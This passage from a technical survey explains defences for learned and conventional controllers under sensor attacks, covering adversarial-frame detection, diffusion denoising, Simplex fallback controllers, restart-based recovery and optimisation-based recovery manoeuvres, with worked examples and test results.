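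For example, the observed frame might make the policy choose "up" with probability 0.9 and "down" with probability 0.1, while the predicted frame gives 0.2 and 0.8. The software adds the two differences, 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, and compares the sum with a threshold. Because the method compares actions instead of pixels, it can detect a change too small to stand out in the image.

The attacker may have altered the earlier frames too. Lin and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because the changes were designed to fool the policy, not the predictor. The altered frames still show almost the true scene. If the attacker replaced whole frames, the predictor would start from a false history, as roll-forward does when false readings get into the trusted data.

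The researchers tested the defence on five Atari games, with a million training frames for each. The agents kept earning good rewards even when a large share of the frames were attacked, and they did better than agents that responded to an alarm with random actions. The attacker knew the policy's weights but not the defence.

Games are a favourable setting because their images follow fixed rules. Lin and colleagues found that detection got worse when the predictor was less accurate. They expected difficulties outside controlled settings, where scenes vary much more.

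### Denoising the observation

Later methods try to clean the observation instead of replacing it. Yang and Xu (2024), in *DMBP*, use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. During training, the software mixes a true value s with random noise ε:

noisy value = √a · s + √(1 − a) · ε

Here a lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller a means more noise. The network learns to estimate ε, and reversing the formula gives an estimate of s. If s is 2, a is 0.81 and ε is 1, the noisy value is 2.236. If the network estimates ε as 0.9, the estimate of s is 2.05. The real model removes noise over several such steps, and DMBP averages 50 parallel attempts.

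DMBP cleans lists of numbers such as joint angles and speeds, not images. It uses the last command and its own earlier estimates, so errors can build up as they do in roll-forward. To limit this, Yang and Xu trained the model on sequences where it had to use its own estimates. When they trained it on single steps instead, errors built up severely.

The tests of DMBP used simulated robots whose policies had learned from recorded data. The table covers two kinds of policy, CQL and Diffusion QL, under an attack designed to change the policy's action as much as possible. A score of 0 corresponds roughly to random behaviour and 100 to an expert.

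| Robot and policy | No attack | Under attack | Under attack, with DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, CQL | 96.9 | 32.1 | 88.9 |
| Hopper, Diffusion QL | 95.7 | 9.9 | 38.3 |
| Walker, CQL | 79.9 | 19.7 | 78.4 |
| Walker, Diffusion QL | 93.1 | 7.2 | 66.1 |
| Half-cheetah, CQL | 47.0 | 29.0 | 46.5 |
| Half-cheetah, Diffusion QL | 47.7 | 22.3 | 34.5 |

The same denoiser brought CQL almost back to normal but left the hopper with Diffusion QL far below its usual score, so a denoiser that works well with one policy may not work well with another. In one test with a different attack and policies trained on expert data, denoising even lowered the hopper's score with Diffusion QL, from 66.7 to 59.2.

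The simulated attacker accounted for the defence only weakly. It tried 20 random changes, passed each through DMBP and kept the one that did the most damage after denoising. An attacker who searched systematically for a change that survives denoising would probably do more damage.

DMBP can also fill in missing readings, which is useful when a sensor has failed. Policies trained on varied data lost little performance when up to five of the hopper's 11 readings, or up to five of the other robots' 17, were missing.

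*ADG* (2025) points out that DMBP needs clean training data. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) adds that engineers have to set the number of denoising steps by hand for different types and amounts of noise. That study added a forecasting module to remove constant offsets from the observations before DMBP corrected the remaining errors. Without this module, DMBP needed to know the true starting state and performed worse.

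For images, *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) combines a diffusion model with a policy trained to be cautious about the true state. The diffusion model brought attacked observations closer to the true ones. It needed enough denoising steps to work well, but each step added time. A faster version did better against small changes, but its performance in the game Pong dropped when the changes were large.

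Denoising can remove a disturbance from an image, but a realistic image of the wrong scene contains no obvious disturbance to remove. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that an attacker who knows the defences can defeat them by changing what the image means, cutting rewards by more than 50%. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences for reinforcement learning, concludes that no defence is yet universally effective.

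### Robots after the correction

A robot's other sensors can expose a false camera image. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) uses a detector that checks whether the camera images are consistent with proprioception, the robot's sense of its own position and movement. When the detector finds an attack, the defence intervenes so that the robot can continue.

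The researchers tested this defence against three kinds of patch attack on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, in 100 simulated runs for each of four groups of tasks. Without the defence, the robot succeeded in 0% to 7% of runs. With it, the success rate was between 58% and 73% on three groups and between 42% and 51% on the fourth, which has longer tasks. The defence didn't reduce performance on clean images. These success rates alone don't show how well the defence would work against a patch designed to pass the consistency check.

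Even a perfect correction can come too late. In *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026), a patch disturbed a simulated robot for a while and was then removed, and the same policy continued from the state the robot had reached. After five action chunks (short sequences of commands from the policy) under attack, only 36.2% of the runs on long tasks were still recoverable. This compares with 87.0% and 89.9% in two sets of control runs, which were used to rule out explanations such as the size of the errors.

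The attack had therefore led the robot into states from which its usual policy could rarely finish the task, even with clean images. Correcting the input sooner would prevent some of these failures. To recover, a robot already in such a state needs more time, a different controller or an easier goal.

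## Falling back to a simple verified controller

A learned controller may be unable to recover even with correct inputs, as happened with the simulated robots that a patch had already led into difficult states. The system can then switch to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. The standard design for this is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software during operation. About 20 years after its introduction, *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) argued that machine learning had made such protection more important.

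Simplex has three parts. The learned controller normally runs the machine, although nobody has proved it safe. The fallback controller is simple enough to verify, but it may do little more than keep the machine out of danger. A decision module checks the state and each command the learned controller proposes, and switches to the fallback if the command could lead to a state the fallback can't handle. The switch doesn't depend on why the command is dangerous, so a training error, an unfamiliar input or a hijacked network can all trigger it.

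### The switching rule

The fallback's recoverable region is the set of states from which it can keep the system safe indefinitely. The decision module has to switch to the fallback before the recovery deadline, while the system is still in this region.

For a linear system, engineers can calculate such a region. In continuous time the system follows x′ = Ax + Bu, where x′ is the rate at which the state changes. A linear fallback, u = Kx, turns this into x′ = (A + BK)x. Engineers then look for a matrix P such that the quantity

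V = xᵀPx

is positive for every state except the resting state, x = 0, and always decreases under the fallback. A quantity with these properties is a Lyapunov function, and it behaves rather like the energy of a swing that is coming to rest. Its rate of change is

V′ = xᵀ[(A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK)]x

If this expression is negative for every nonzero state x, V decreases from all of those states, so a system that starts with V below 1 can never reach V = 1. If all the states with V below 1 are in the safe set, the fallback can keep the system safe if it starts in any of them.

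The actuators must also be able to carry out the commands. If Kx requires more force than the motors can deliver, the formula for V′ no longer describes the machine. *Preserving Physical Safety Under Cyber Attacks* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes a method that computes K and P together, with both the safety limits and the actuator limits as constraints.

During operation, the decision module checks whether V would still be below 1 after the next time step. It can simulate the proposed command, or compute all the states the command could lead to if its effect is uncertain. An option that needs less computation is to shrink the region in advance by the furthest the state can move in one step, and switch whenever the state is outside the smaller region.

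A system with a single number as its state shows how this works. Suppose

x′ = x + u

and u must lie between −1 and 1. Without a command, x moves away from zero faster and faster, like a pole tipping over. At x = 1, the strongest opposing command only holds the state where it is, and beyond that point no command can bring it back. The system is recoverable only while |x| is below 1.

With the fallback u = −2x, the equation becomes x′ = −x, so the state returns towards zero. If V = 4x², then V′ = −8x², and V is below 1 when |x| is below 0.5. The fallback's command also stays within its limits in this range. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, the learned controller can apply u = +1 when x is below about 0.36, or u = 0 when x is below about 0.45. Above these values, each command would take x past 0.5 within a step, so the decision module switches to the fallback.

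### Conservatism

The calculated region in this example is only half as wide as the range from which recovery is possible. At x = 0.8, the fallback commands −1.6 and the actuator delivers −1, which is still enough to bring the state back, but the decision module would have switched away from the learned controller much earlier. A gentler fallback, u = −1.1x, would widen the region to |x| below 0.91, but the state would return to zero at a tenth of the speed.

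The problem can be worse with more dimensions, because an ellipsoid may fit poorly inside the safe set. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, published in October 2026, addresses this by constructing safe regions for several candidate fallbacks during operation. According to the paper, the way engineers describe the recoverable region limits the switching rule. It also cites a drone with several layers of fallback control, whose designers gave no proof of safety or stability.

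Extending the calculation beyond linear systems is difficult. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) covers systems that combine linear dynamics with jumps between modes. It points out that some methods need a Lyapunov function for the main controller as well, which is hard to find if that controller is learned. For nonlinear systems in general, there is no direct method for constructing a verified fallback and its switching rule.

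### Restarting the attacked computer

An intruder who controls the computer could disable both the fallback and the decision module. To protect against this, *Reset-based recovery for real-time cyber-physical systems with temporal safety constraints* (Abad, Mancuso and colleagues, 2016) proposes running the fallback on a separate unit while the main one reboots. Rebooting without a fallback would be dangerous because the physical process continues while the controller is off.

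Later designs omit the second controller. *Guaranteed Physical Security with Restart-Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2018) relies instead on the machine's inertia to give the computer time to restart.

*Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure in detail. After each restart, the computer loads clean software from read-only memory and keeps its network and debugging connections closed. The fallback controller steadies the machine while another program calculates when the next restart must happen and sends that time to a separate hardware timer. The timer accepts only one setting per restart, so an intruder can't postpone the next one. Then the connections open and the main controller takes over. The researchers call the isolated period after the restart the secure execution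 interval, a term Lu and colleagues use differently.

The calculation assumes that the attacker takes over as soon as the connections open and stays in control until the reboot is complete. The next restart is early enough if three conditions hold:

1. No sequence of commands can take the system out of the safe set before the reboot is complete.
2. From any state it could be in by then, the fallback can keep it in the safe set for a further period.
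3. By the end of that period, the fallback has brought it into the region where V is below 1.

For the system x′ = x + u, the worst command from a positive state is u = +1. The state then follows x(t) = (x₀ + 1)eᵗ − 1 and reaches the limit of 1 after ln(2 / (1 + x₀)) seconds. The table compares this time with 0.39 seconds, the reboot time measured on the researchers' control board. The actuators keep carrying out the last command during the reboot, so the attack continues until the computer is running again.

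| State when the attacker takes over | Time until recovery is impossible | Longest wait before the reboot has to start |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.69 s | 0.30 s |
| x = 0.25 | 0.47 s | 0.08 s |
| x = 0.5 | 0.29 s | No safe wait |

At x = 0.5, the computer has to stay isolated until the fallback has brought the state below about 0.35. A real design would also need a margin, because recovery from just below 1 is slow. From x = 0.9, the strongest opposing command takes 1.6 seconds to bring the state back to 0.5.

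Abdi and colleagues applied the method to a small laboratory helicopter and a simulated warehouse. The helicopter could go at most 1.23 seconds before the next restart, and the warehouse up to 6,235 seconds (about an hour and three quarters). The main controller was available 64.3% of the time on the helicopter and 99.9% of the time in the warehouse, as weighted averages over different operating conditions.

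In tests on the real helicopter, simulated attacks stopped the controller, falsified readings inside the software or turned off the fans as soon as the connections opened. The helicopter never hit the surface, but in the last test it spent nearly all its time rebooting or stabilising itself and made no progress on its planned path. In the warehouse test, the attacker turned on both heaters while it was 45 degrees outside, but the computer restarted before the room reached its 30-degree limit.

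The 2019 version can also run the trusted software in a protected part of the processor, without rebooting. This avoids the reboot delay, and it made the region in which the helicopter could manoeuvre 234% larger. However, the hardware required is generally more expensive, and a slow system such as the warehouse gains little from it.

Restarting at fixed intervals without the calculation gives no such guarantee and can increase the risk. In one theoretical example from Abdi and colleagues, attacks are most likely to succeed around 30 or 350 seconds after a start. Restarting every 20 seconds raises the chance that damage has occurred by any given time between 100 and 380 seconds, because the system keeps returning to its vulnerable early phase. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* also considers restarting only after a crash, which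 leaves an intruder in control for as long as the software keeps running.

A reboot removes malicious code but leaves the weakness that let the attacker in. Altered code can also survive a reboot if it is in the stored copy of the software. Hounsinou, Banerjee and colleagues (2021), in *Work-in-Progress*, propose a secure boot mechanism for this case, while Abdi and colleagues assume the attacker can't alter the stored software.

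A restart also doesn't fix a learned controller's own mistakes. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues) combines restarts with a verified controller for nonlinear systems, so the system can use an unverified neural network for complex tasks.

### Neural Simplex and handing control back

In the original Simplex architecture, the main controller stayed disabled after a dangerous command until someone re-enabled it. This was safe, but a single mistake could end the mission. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the neural network automatically and retrains the network while the fallback controller runs.

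Returning control to the network too early causes rapid switching. Suppose the fallback in the example above hands back control at x = 0.49 and the network immediately applies u = +1. The state reaches 0.5 in less than a hundredth of a second, so the two controllers would alternate at almost every step. On a real machine, this could cause jerky movements and wear out the actuators. If the fallback waits until x = 0.2, the network has at least 0.22 seconds before the state reaches 0.5 again. Safety filters, which adjust a controller's commands instead of replacing the controller, can also cause rapid switching, and the October 2026 paper gives this as one reason to consider Simplex.

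Phan and colleagues use two alternative conditions for returning control to the network. The first is that the network wouldn't trigger another switch when simulated for several steps. The second is that the state is far enough from the switching boundary. Neither choice affects the safety guarantee, because the decision module keeps checking commands after the return. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), on learned path-following controllers, also requires the system to be safe and stable before the switch back.

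A simulated rover illustrates the distance condition. Its top speed is 0.8 metres per second and its strongest braking is 1.6 metres per second squared, so it can stop in 0.2 metres. Adding a safety distance of 0.2 metres and 0.01 metres for gaps between sensors gives a threshold of 0.41 metres. When the rover is at top speed, the fallback has to take over if the nearest obstacle would be closer than this after the next step. It returns control only when the distance is at least 0.81 metres, which leaves several steps before another switch could be necessary.

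While the fallback drives the rover, the network still outputs commands, but the rover does not execute them. A simulator calculates the effect of each command, and the training software heavily penalises any that would have triggered a switch to the fallback. Over 10,000 runs, the fallback took over in 456 and the network received about 71,000 updates. The table shows how the network then performed by itself from 1,000 starting positions.

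| Result | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 970 |
| Proposed an unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 22 |

Retraining made the network safer, but the number of runs that timed out rose before it fell. Even the final network proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 runs, so it still needed the fallback. The obstacles stayed in the same places during training and testing, so these figures don't measure how well the rover would handle an unfamiliar course.

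Phan and colleagues also tested a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. They deliberately undertrained its network, which proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 tests before retraining and in none afterward.

The penalties were essential for training the networks to avoid dangerous commands. In a separate experiment with an inverted pendulum, the researchers replaced each dangerous command during training with a safe one and trained the network on the replacement. These networks still proposed dangerous commands in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalised for their own dangerous commands proposed none. A network may therefore learn little about what to avoid if a fallback corrects its commands without penalising it.

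These experiments covered mistakes by the network, not attacks. After an attack, being far from the boundary isn't enough to justify returning control to the network. The system also needs to verify that its software is clean and its inputs are trustworthy. Otherwise the same attack can cause another switch, and retraining on false readings could teach the network the wrong response.

### Verifying each plan instead of the fallback

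Engineers may have a capable fallback that they can't verify, such as another neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by checking individual plans during operation instead of verifying the fallback in advance.

At each step, the learned controller proposes one command, and the fallback controller adds a sequence of commands that should then keep the system safe. The decision module simulates the combined sequence. If the sequence is safe and ends in a state from which the system can stay safe indefinitely, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If not, or if the check takes too long, the module uses the next command from the last sequence it stored.

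The system starts with a safe plan, and the decision module replaces it only with another plan it has checked, so a safe plan is always available. Both controllers can therefore be wrong without causing a collision. This safety proof assumes that the decision module is correct and that the model of the system is accurate. If an attacker changed the commands on their way to the actuators, the machine would no longer follow the plan that the module had checked.

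In one simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle at the same time. The decision module rejected the proposed plan 10 times, and all the robots reached their targets. No two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7.

In other simulations, groups of F-16 aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle and had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. The fallback used neural networks that compressed a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let the separation fall to 175 feet, while Black-Box Simplex kept it to at least 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft, it kept them at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

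With four aircraft, the networks alone were also safe and kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them get as close as 1,600 feet because it made smaller changes to their planned routes. The method is less conservative than the networks it uses, but such narrow margins depend heavily on the accuracy of the model.

Computing time can also be a problem. The researchers' laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that speed, simulating a minute of flight for 15 aircraft, one after another, would take about 16 seconds, but the controllers choose a new manoeuvre every two seconds. The system stays safe if a check finishes late, but the learned controller's manoeuvre isn't carried out.

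### Stopping, landing and switching off

Many fallbacks are simple rules, such as the roadside stop described earlier. Mehmood and colleagues also suggest sending a drone to the nearest emergency landing site, or flying fixed-wing aircraft in separate circles until a person intervenes. Such rules are easier to verify than a neural network, but each is safe only under certain conditions.

Phan and colleagues' braking rule assumes that obstacles don't move, so it wouldn't be enough on a road. Landing needs suitable ground within reach, and an aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs out.

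Switching off is not always safe either. Turning off the fans was the worst attack in the helicopter tests, and a warehouse in hot weather needs its cooling. In the artificial pancreas, the fallback turns off the insulin pump, but this can't remove insulin already in the body. The decision module therefore has to stop the pump before the patient has received too much. Its check covers only dangerously low blood sugar, not the high blood sugar that could result from leaving the pump off too long.

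*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* notes that engineers have to design the switching rule for each system. They also need to plan what happens after the fallback because, as Abdi and colleagues point out, it keeps a machine safe but doesn't advance its mission.

### A verified controller with false readings

A proof that the fallback controller is safe usually assumes that the controller has access to the system's true state. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers can observe the full state. Abdi and colleagues consider attacks that alter sensor readings inside the software, because a restart removes the attacker, but they exclude false satellite signals and other interference with the sensors themselves.

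In the system x′ = x + u, suppose the true state is 0 and an attacker subtracts 0.6 from every reading. The decision module receives −0.6, which is outside the recoverable region, and switches to the fallback. The fallback applies u = +1 and pushes the healthy system away from zero. After about 0.1 seconds the reading is back inside the region, so recovery appears to be working. If the fallback stays in control, the true state passes 1 after 1.8 seconds and the system can no longer be recovered, even though the reading is then 0.4, still well inside the region.

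The fallback behaved as its designers had verified. Running it on separate hardware wouldn't have helped, because it would have received the same false reading. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the architecture to perception, the earlier stage that interprets sensor data, so a safety component can work with the learned one before a controller acts on the result.

Another option is to give the fallback a reconstructed state, but the guarantee must then account for estimation error. In this example, the fallback keeps |x| below 0.5 as long as the error is smaller than 0.25. At x = 0.5, an error of that size can weaken its command from −1 to −0.5, which is just enough to stop the state from growing. The decision module also has to switch earlier, because if the estimate is 0.3 and the error could be 0.2, the true state could be 0.5. If the estimate starts accurate and drifts by 0.05 per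 second, the guarantee lasts five seconds.

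## Computing a recovery manoeuvre from a model

A fallback controller follows the same rule in every emergency, whether the system has half a second or half a minute to recover. If engineers have a good model of the system, the software can instead compute a manoeuvre for the specific emergency. It searches for a sequence of commands that takes the system from its estimated state to the target set in time, without leaving the safe set. Lu and colleagues would call this deep recovery, and a learned controller does not control the system during the manoeuvre.

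### Recovery as an optimisation problem

The car approaching a stopped queue gets its alarm at 1.0 second and finishes its diagnosis at 1.25 seconds. It estimates by roll-forward that it is 75 metres from the queue and travelling at 20 metres per second. It has to stop at least 5 metres short, which leaves 70 metres. Braking steadily at 20² / (2 × 70) = 2.86 metres per second squared stops the car in 7.0 seconds, and the brakes can deliver up to 5 metres per second squared.

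One formula is enough for a car on a straight road. A quadcopter has 12 state variables and four commands that affect one another, so it needs a more general method. The software treats every future state and command as an unknown and searches for values that satisfy these constraints:

- x(0) = x̂. The plan starts from the reconstructed state.
- x(i+1) = Ax(i) + Bu(i). Each state follows from the previous state and command.
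- u(i) ∈ U. The actuators can deliver every command.
- x(i) ∈ S, for every step i from 0 to N. The system stays in the safe set.
- x(i) ∈ T, for every step i from D to N. The system is in the target set by the deadline, D, and stays there until the plan ends at step N.

For the car, x contains the speed and the distance to the queue, and u is the braking command, between 0 and 5. The safe set requires a distance of at least 5 metres, and the target set also requires a speed of zero. With 0.1-second steps and 7 seconds to stop, the software has to choose 70 commands.

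Many plans satisfy these constraints. The car could brake at 2.86 m/s² for the full 7 seconds, or coast for 1.5 seconds and then brake as hard as possible for 4 seconds. Both plans stop it 5 metres from the queue.

### The linear programme

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues formulated the problem as a linear programme, in which every constraint is a linear equation or inequality. Fast solvers exist for such problems. This version has no objective to minimise, so it accepts any plan that meets the constraints. The plan must put the system in the target set at the deadline and ends there, so N equals D.

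The plans can be erratic, because the solver searches along the boundary of what the constraints allow. In one simulated electrical circuit, the recovery commands first drove the voltage low, then brought it back just in time. A car that coasts towards a queue of traffic and brakes at the last moment behaves similarly.

The advantage is speed. Over 15 tests, the whole computation took between 0.74 and 11 milliseconds, at most 55% of a control step. The researchers also tried larger problems, using a model of a heated rod. A ten-step plan took 24 milliseconds with 20 temperatures along the rod and 106 milliseconds with 45, about half of the 200-millisecond control step. Most of that time went on setting up the problem rather than solving it.

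### Allowing for errors

A plan that is safe in the model may be unsafe in reality. Suppose the model's prediction is wrong by at most ε after one step. After i steps, the error is at most

ε(1 + |A| + |A|² + … + |A|ⁱ⁻¹)

where |A| measures how much the dynamics can magnify a difference in one step. If ε is 0.01 and |A| is 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.1. If |A| is 1.1, the bound is 0.16 after 10 steps but 11.6 after 50. The linear programme is therefore suited to short manoeuvres.

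To allow for these errors, the software shrinks the safe and target sets before planning. In the electric motor example, Zhang and colleagues narrowed the safe range from 0–10 to 1–9 radians per second and the target range from 3.5–4.5 to 3.7–4.3. If the predicted speed stays within the narrower ranges, the real speed stays within the original ones. Uncertainty about the starting state requires a further reduction at each step.

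Suppose the car's true speed has been 0.5 metres per second higher than the estimate since the attack began. The car travels an extra 0.6 metres before it brakes and an extra 3.5 metres during the 7.0 seconds of braking. These 4.1 extra metres leave it about 0.9 metres from the queue. The 5-metre margin has prevented a collision, but the car has left the safe set.

A plan that allows for this error has to aim for a larger gap. If the plan is to stop 9 metres short, the car brakes at 3.03 metres per second squared for 6.6 seconds. With the same speed error, it stops just over 5 metres from the queue. Braking harder also shortens the manoeuvre, so the error has less time to grow.

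### The quadratic version

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Attack-recovery for Cyber-physical Systems Using Linear-quadratic Regulator*, kept the constraints and added a cost, so that the software chooses the best plan instead of any valid one. With x* as the reference state the system should return to, the cost is

J = Σᵢ [(x(i) − x*)ᵀQ(x(i) − x*) + u(i)ᵀRu(i)] + (x(N) − x*)ᵀQ_f(x(N) − x*)

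The sum runs over the steps from 0 to N − 1. The matrix Q penalises deviation from the reference at these steps, Q_f penalises deviation in the final state, and R penalises large commands. Engineers can raise Q for a faster return or R for a gentler one.

Squaring gives one large command a higher penalty than several small ones with the same total. If only the car's commands count, 70 steps of braking at 2.86 have a penalty of about 570, while 40 steps at 5 have a penalty of 1,000. The quadratic version therefore results in steady braking rather than coasting and then stopping hard.

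The 2021 method also keeps the system in the target set for a while after the deadline, which gives operators time to reset the attacked sensors before the original controller takes over again. The method also accounts for its own computing time. The machine keeps carrying out the last command while the software computes a plan, so the plan starts from the state the machine should have reached when the computation finishes. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 2 metres in each tenth of a second of computing.

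Quadratic problems take longer to solve, and in most of the tests a general-purpose solver needed more than a control step. The researchers reduced the time with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits the problem into two easier ones. The solver first finds the best states for a given set of commands, then the best commands for those states. It measures how far the states differ from what the commands would produce, adjusts the penalty for that mismatch, and repeats both steps until the mismatch is negligible.

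### Fifteen attacks on linear systems

The 2021 tests covered five simulated systems and three attacks on each. A bias attack added or subtracted a fixed value, for example subtracting 2 metres from the quadrotor's altitude reading. A replay attack substituted old readings, and a delay attack held readings back by a second. The detection delay ranged from 0.5 seconds for the turning vehicle to 3.9 seconds for the motor. The table shows the safe and target ranges and the computing times across the three attacks. The control step was 100 milliseconds for the motor and 20 milliseconds for the others.

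| System and quantity | Safe range | Target range | Linear programme | Quadratic, general solver | Quadratic, ADMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning vehicle, speed difference between wheels | −2.7 to 2.7 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8–1.0 ms | 24–27 ms | 1.7–2.0 ms |
| RLC circuit, capacitor voltage | 0 to 7 | 2.9 to 3.1 | 1.2–2.5 ms | 23–35 ms | 2.0–3.8 ms |
| Motor, angle | −4 to 4 | −1.67 to −1.47 | 1.8–3.9 ms | 68–83 ms | 3.2–4.5 ms |
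| Aircraft, pitch angle | 0 to 2 | 0.68 to 0.72 | 4.8–10.8 ms | 62–81 ms | 20–27 ms |
| Quadrotor, altitude | −1 to 8 | 3.9 to 4.1 | 8.1–11.3 ms | 44–80 ms | 25–39 ms |

Without recovery, the system reached an unsafe state in 5 of the 15 cases. Shallow recovery, which kept the original controller running on estimated readings, missed the deadline in 8 cases, because a controller tuned for normal operation may correct a large deviation too slowly. The linear programme met the deadline every time but took a roundabout path in 9 cases. The quadratic version also met every deadline, took direct paths and kept the system in the target set afterwards.

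The test conditions favoured both planning methods. The simulated systems were linear, so the planning model was almost exactly right. In one of the 2020 tests on the turning vehicle, the estimated starting state was uncertain by only about a millionth of a metre per second. The original controllers were all conventional, so the shallow recovery results don't show how quickly a neural network would have brought the systems back.

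### Replanning for nonlinear systems

Most real machines are nonlinear, and a linear model of them is accurate only near the state it was made for. For example, a linear model of the system x′ = x² + u made at x = 1 replaces x² with 2x − 1. This gives 1.20 instead of 1.21 at x = 1.1, which is close enough for planning, but 5 instead of 9 at x = 3. An attack that pushes the system far from its normal state can therefore make the linear model useless for planning the recovery.

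Zhang, Sridhar and colleagues, in *Real-Time Data-Predictive Attack-Recovery for Complex Cyber-Physical Systems*, address this with model predictive control. The software makes a plan, carries out the first few commands and then plans again with a new linear model. In detail:

1. After the alarm, it calculates which states the machine could be in and how long recovery can take. It uses Flow*, a tool for reachability analysis of nonlinear systems.
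2. It builds a linear model around the estimated state and solves a quadratic problem like the one from 2021.
3. While the machine carries out the first T commands, the software predicts the state they will lead to and solves the next problem from there.
4. Before the machine carries out a plan, the software checks it against the full nonlinear model. If the plan could reach an unsafe state, a fail-safe method takes over.

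Each new problem covers a shorter period than the last, because the end of the manoeuvre is getting closer, so the computation becomes lighter.

This method also uses the sensors that the diagnosis has cleared, whereas the 2020 and 2021 methods ignore every sensor after an alarm. If the attacker has falsified only the car's distance reading, the speed sensor can supply the true speed throughout, and the 4.1-metre error never builds up. If every sensor reading is false, replanning updates the linear model but adds no new information about the car, so the estimate still drifts.

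### Tests on a reactor, a drone and a ship

The researchers simulated a chemical reactor, a quadrotor and a naval vessel, each with one biased sensor.

| System | Reference | Bias | Detection delay | Safe range | Target range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | 300 K | −30 K | 1 s | 250–360 K | 299–301 K |
| Quadrotor altitude | 5 m | −1 m | 0.2 s | 0–200 m | 4.8–5.2 m |
| Vessel speed | 0.55 m/s | −0.5 m/s | 10 s | 0–150 m/s | 0.5–0.9 m/s |

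The new method brought the systems closer to their reference states than the linear programme, the quadratic version and software sensors like those of Choi and colleagues did. The linear programme and the software sensors failed to bring the reactor into the target range by the deadline, and the quadratic version failed to do so for the quadrotor.

Further tests on the reactor varied one condition at a time. The software sensors and the new method both succeeded with a bias of −25 K, but only the new method did with −30 or −35 K. Similarly, the software sensors met the deadline after a detection delay of 0.5 seconds but not after 1.0 or 1.4 seconds. The new method also coped with noise of up to 0.4. At 0.6, it reached the target range but had difficulty staying there, because the healthy sensor's readings were too noisy to correct the estimate.

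Only the reactor tests provide much evidence about safety, because the vessel and the quadrotor stayed within their safe ranges even without recovery. The vessel's safe range extended to 150 metres per second, more than 270 times its normal speed. The researchers also used noise that was always positive, because noise in both directions largely cancels out and would have hidden the differences between the methods.

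The new method also needed more computing time than the linear programme or the quadratic version, and the researchers ran it on a 64-processor server. They suggest replanning less often on slower computers. Planning directly with the nonlinear model would be most accurate, but it takes too long in an emergency.

After the manoeuvre, the original controller resumes control. Zhang and colleagues assume that the target set lies inside a region where this controller can keep the system under control. Engineers can compute such a region for many conventional controllers. For a neural network, they would have to establish the region by verification or extensive testing, or choose a target well inside the conditions the network was trained on.

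### When there is no plan

The solver sometimes finds that no sequence of commands meets all the constraints. This can happen even when the system could still recover. For example, the conservative deadline from the 2020 method leaves no valid plan for the car at 1.25 seconds, even though braking gently for 7 seconds would stop it safely.

In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues describe their method as sound but not complete. Any plan it finds works as long as the errors stay within the assumed limits, but it may not find a plan even when one exists.

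In a test with a quadrotor under a bias attack, raising the limit on the disturbance at each step, which covers both sensor noise and external forces, shortened the time for which the software could guarantee safety. At a limit of 0.0001, the lowest setting, the software could guarantee that the quadrotor would stay in the target range for 191 steps (3.8 seconds) after the deadline. At 0.0007, the guarantee lasted only 6 steps (0.12 seconds), which is unlikely to be enough time to reset a sensor. At 0.0008, there was no solution because the allowance for errors had become larger than the target range.

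The tests on nonlinear systems had a similar problem. The linear programme and the quadratic version often calculated deadlines too short for any plan to meet, because their models contained large errors. The researchers had to give both methods other deadlines to make a comparison possible.

A recovery system therefore needs a response for when the solver fails. It could accept a wider target, switch to a fallback controller, or extend the deadline if a more careful calculation shows that this is safe. It has to choose while the fallback can still work, so time spent on a failed search also counts against the deadline.

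### When the model is wrong

A wrong model is more dangerous than a failed search, because the software may treat an unsafe plan as safe. Suppose the car's brakes are worn and deliver only 80% of the commanded braking. The gentle plan then produces 2.29 metres per second squared instead of 2.86, and the car hits the queue at about 7.6 metres per second. Full braking would have produced 4 metres per second squared and stopped the car 25 metres short. Minimising the quadratic cost made the ride smoother but used nearly all the available distance, leaving too little room for this error.

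Feedback would help here. If the speed sensor is intact and the software replans continuously, it detects that the car is slowing less than expected and commands more braking. Even with the wrong model, the car stops about 3.9 metres from the queue, slightly outside the safe set but without a collision.

The guarantees don't cover worn brakes unless engineers included their effect in the error limit. Raising the limit covers more faults but shrinks the target and safe sets, and if the limit is too large, no recovery plan exists. Disturbances such as gusts may have no clear maximum, in which case any limit the engineers choose leaves some risk.

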